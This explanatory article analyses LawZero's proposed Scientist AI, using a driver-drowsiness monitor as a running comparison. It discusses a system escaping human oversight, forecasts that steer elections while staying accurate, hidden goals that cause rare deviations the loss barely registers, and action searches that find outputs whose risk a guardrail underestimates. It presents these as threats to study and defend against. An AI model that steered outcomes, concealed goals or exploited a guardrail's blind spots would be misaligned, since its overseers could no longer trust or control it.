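The safeguard against such rewards is consequence-invariant training. No part of the training process may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers have had, would have or are hoped to have once somebody reads them. This applies to the loss, the rule for adjusting parameters, and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Developers would violate this requirement if they released three checkpoints and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, because forecasts can come true by influencing events. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it kept whichever detector scored best in its own cars.

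The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and LawZero may add any effects it later observes to a larger dataset for the next training run. Such retraining spoiled the drowsiness detector in the earlier example because the driver was labeled "alert" with no record that an alarm had just woken them. Scientist AI treats each published answer as an event with effects, so a later version could learn that the driver had been drowsy until the alarm sounded.

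The rule may be harder to keep over several generations of a product. If customers left because they disliked the forecasts, and the developer changed the training recipe until they came back, their approval would have influenced the system through the developer's decisions. The same thing happens when a carmaker makes its driver monitor less sensitive after complaints.

### Recording claims as claims

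To guard against imitation, software would sort the Predictor's training data into two kinds of record. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, one record would correctly state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made the false claim in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

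When the network learns to explain a record of someone making a claim, it must also estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Users can then use the format reserved for facts to ask whether the claim is true, rather than asking what someone would say about it.

A collection of driver videos could keep the same distinction. An engineer would record that a certain observer rated the driver sleepy, at night, from video alone, rather than label the clip "drowsy". The record would be correct even if the observer was wrong, and the driver's actual state would be a separate question.

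The earlier detector that predicted its labellers shows what this could gain. It learned to output 0.50 because observers rated 70% of drowsy drivers and 20% of alert ones as drowsy. A system that represents the driver's state separately can work backwards to the true rate. If *p* is the share of drowsy drivers, then

0.70*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.50, so *p* = 0.60

But the system needs evidence for the 70% and 20%, such as clips of drivers who also took a reaction test. The ratings alone would fit equally well if the observers were perfect and the true share were 50%. Sleep researchers can run the reaction test, but for questions about politics or people's motives, the Predictor would have to rely almost entirely on claims.

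Bengio and colleagues expect the network to manage this because one fact can explain many claims by different people in different languages, so a model that includes the fact explains the data more simply. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the theorems and program outputs mainly teach the network the format for facts. The network would then apply that format to subjects where nobody can supply verified answers. If it did this badly, Bengio expects it to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would at least be a safe way to fail.

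It could also fail while the Predictor remained confident. In subjects without verified answers, the Predictor might learn to use the format for facts to mean "what a careful author would write", and it would then be predicting the labeller after all. Bengio and colleagues treat the success of this step as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing answers to the same claim in the two formats. They also concede that the network could contain knowledge that it cannot express in words, which no question would reveal.

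### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if the target of training is harmless, training might produce a dangerous network before reaching it. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is very unlikely.

Designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of that event if the answer goes out and if it does not. It then compares the two on the log-odds scale:

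added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

If the added risk reaches a threshold, the system doesn't answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm from answering. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1% (an invented figure), answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, for an added risk of 3.7.

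A Predictor counts as dangerous if, with the guardrail on, its answers together raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit. The theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we sort randomly initialised networks into narrow bands by their loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that the network is dangerous would be at most one in a million at every step of training.

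The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could gradually harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

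The researchers offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example makes *R* look smaller than it may be, because errors in neural networks often share a cause. If one Predictor in 10,000 failed to recognise flattery as harmful and therefore approved all 10,000 replies, *R* would be at least 10⁻⁴. OpenAI's researchers found something similar in their misaligned models, where one pattern of internal activity influenced answers on many unrelated subjects. Those were ordinary language models, and Scientist AI might not develop such a pattern, but a single cause can clearly lead a network to make thousands of coordinated errors.

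The argument for a small *C* is that nothing in the training signal rewards harm, so training does not directly select for dangerous networks. They could still become more common by accident, if whatever makes a network dangerous also helps it to predict. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Finding many dangerous networks in one band would refute the claim that *R* is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

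Bengio and colleagues also assume that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This is not guaranteed, because many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot. The bound leaves out several other dangers:

- deliberate misuse by people
- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged
- questions designed to trick the system
- several Predictors interacting
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power

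Most driver monitor failures are of the last kind, uncoordinated mistakes. A detector that misses even one sleepy driver can cause a death.

### Accurate forecasts that steer

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a trusted AI's forecast could decide an election, making the forecast accurate whichever candidate it named. For example, a candidate might have a 40% chance of winning if the published forecast is 40%, and a 60% chance if it is 60%. Both forecasts would be equally accurate, so a system that was free to choose between them could influence the result without losing accuracy.

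In Scientist AI, the Predictor answers separate questions about what would happen if each forecast were published, and each question has one correct answer. The scaffold, which is ordinary code outside the network, chooses the forecast instead of the Predictor. It searches for one that would still be right after publication. If there are several, it chooses by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

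This makes the choice visible, which is an improvement, but whoever writes the rules still influences the election. The method also needs good answers about publications that never take place. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes getting such answers as an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also analyse a simpler case, in which a marker moves left or right one step at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the Predictor's forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could forecast 70% for "right" whenever the marker was to the left of position 10, and 30% whenever it was to the right. These accurate forecasts would keep the marker near 10.

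A fully consequence-invariant Predictor could not do this. Nothing in the past distinguishes left from right, so its forecasts must stay the same when the two are swapped. If it forecasts 70% for "right" at position 5, it must forecast 30% at position −5, which pushes the marker away from 10. The rule still allows it to pull the marker towards 0 from both sides, because that pattern is symmetric. Real elections and markets seldom have such symmetries, and the researchers have not worked out how much steering the rule would prevent there. They apply the symmetry requirement to the training process, because a half-trained network will almost certainly not meet it.

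### Goals that training never rewarded

A network might also develop a goal because pursuing goals helps it to predict. According to a discussion under the post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* on the forum LessWrong, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects is more general than a collection of rules of thumb, so the model that best predicts the data may be such a system. One commenter objected that developers usually make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, which does not require an agent that wants its predictions to match reality.

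Bengio and colleagues answer that a perfectly trained Predictor would equal the posterior, which has no goals. They conclude that a hidden goal could do damage only by making the Predictor's answers deviate from the posterior, which would raise the loss. The network also has to give probabilities for the statements in its explanations, and Bengio and colleagues expect a strategy to be hard to hide there.

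The loss does little to prevent rare deviations, though. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and a Predictor answers one in ten thousand of them badly enough to add 5 to the loss on that question. Its average loss rises by 0.01 × 0.0001 × 5, or 0.000005, which developers would probably never notice. The researchers therefore also rely on the claim that such selective failures are rare and that training does not select for them. That seems a good argument against expecting the goals that a reward would have created. It is less convincing if goal-directed networks are better at prediction, because training would then select for them, and *C* could be large.

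### Agents, competition and the missing prototype

A Predictor does not act, but anyone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carry that action out. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised this as an old criticism of the plan. Bengio now wants to use the Predictor this way deliberately, by asking it for actions likely to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal.

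A search over actions can find the ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates, as the search over camera plans did in the earlier example. Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand an agent trained separately to defeat it. The proposed solution is to train one network as both agent and guardrail, and to reject actions where its estimate of harm is unreliable. This could work for a developer who follows the whole method, but it would not stop anyone else from attaching a reckless agent to a good Predictor. The 2026 theorem does not cover agents of either kind.

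Scientist AI might also fall behind mainstream systems, which learn by trying things out. Bengio replied in the interview that it could learn from records of what other agents did, and that an agent built on top could choose useful experiments. He doesn't expect training to cost much more, because Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and nearly the same raw text as current models. He also expects better performance, because the Predictor would learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. These hopes are reasonable, but testing them requires a trained system.

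LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor by the end of July 2026. The theoretical paper lists requirements but contains no experiments and no algorithm for sorting text into facts and claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two plans. LawZero could train models of under 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, or fine-tune a larger existing model, which would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee.

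In early experiments, slight fine-tuning on anything lowered most open models' benchmark scores, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on the benchmarks. This makes it difficult to measure how much honesty training reduces a model's ability. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio thought a competitive model would need billions of dollars. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

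### Comparison with a driver monitor

A driver monitor and the proposed Predictor both learn from data that their outputs cannot change, but the Predictor has few of the other features that make a monitor safe.

| Feature | Driver monitor | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Fixed labels | Posterior from a fixed dataset and prior |
| Possible outputs | A warning or silence | A probability for almost any statement, with explanations |
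| Task | Estimating one driver's state | Answering questions on any subject |
| Human-set threshold | How likely drowsiness must be before the car warns | How much an answer may add to the risk of harm |
| Effect of staying silent | A sleepy driver may crash | Assumed to be safe |
| Independent check | Reaction tests and other measurements | Often none |

Only the fixed labels stop a driver monitor from learning to stay silent because drivers dislike warnings. This is the part of the monitor's safety that Scientist AI could keep, as long as its developers also followed the rule about choosing checkpoints.

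A driver monitor has only a few possible outputs, which limits the harm it can do. A Predictor outputs only a probability, but its users choose the questions and can combine the answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so a patient user could extract a detailed plan. Scientist AI therefore needs a guardrail that a driver monitor does not.

A monitor has only one task, so its faults affect only that task. A Predictor uses the same network to answer users and to estimate whether its answers are harmful, so a single error in the network could affect both the answer and the check on it.

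The threshold lets people decide which errors are worse without building that decision into the network. In the terms of Fornasiere and colleagues, a classifier trained with the ordinary loss has no preference between outcomes, but one trained with double weight on one class does. If 20% of a group of drivers are drowsy, doubling the weight of "drowsy" examples would raise the detector's output for that group from 0.20 to 0.33. Engineers could get the same warnings by keeping the ordinary loss and lowering the threshold from 0.33 to 0.20. A threshold change is easier to inspect and reverse, although the detector would gain nothing by influencing the driver in either case.

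People also set the threshold for Scientist AI, which Bengio calls a "normative choice", but this threshold is harder to set well. Engineers can check a driver monitor's warnings against reaction tests, but nobody can easily verify an estimated 2% chance that an answer will contribute to a disaster years later. The guardrail is also based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Driver monitoring is one of these situations, because a guardrail that withheld warnings in uncertain cases would leave sleepy drivers without a warning.
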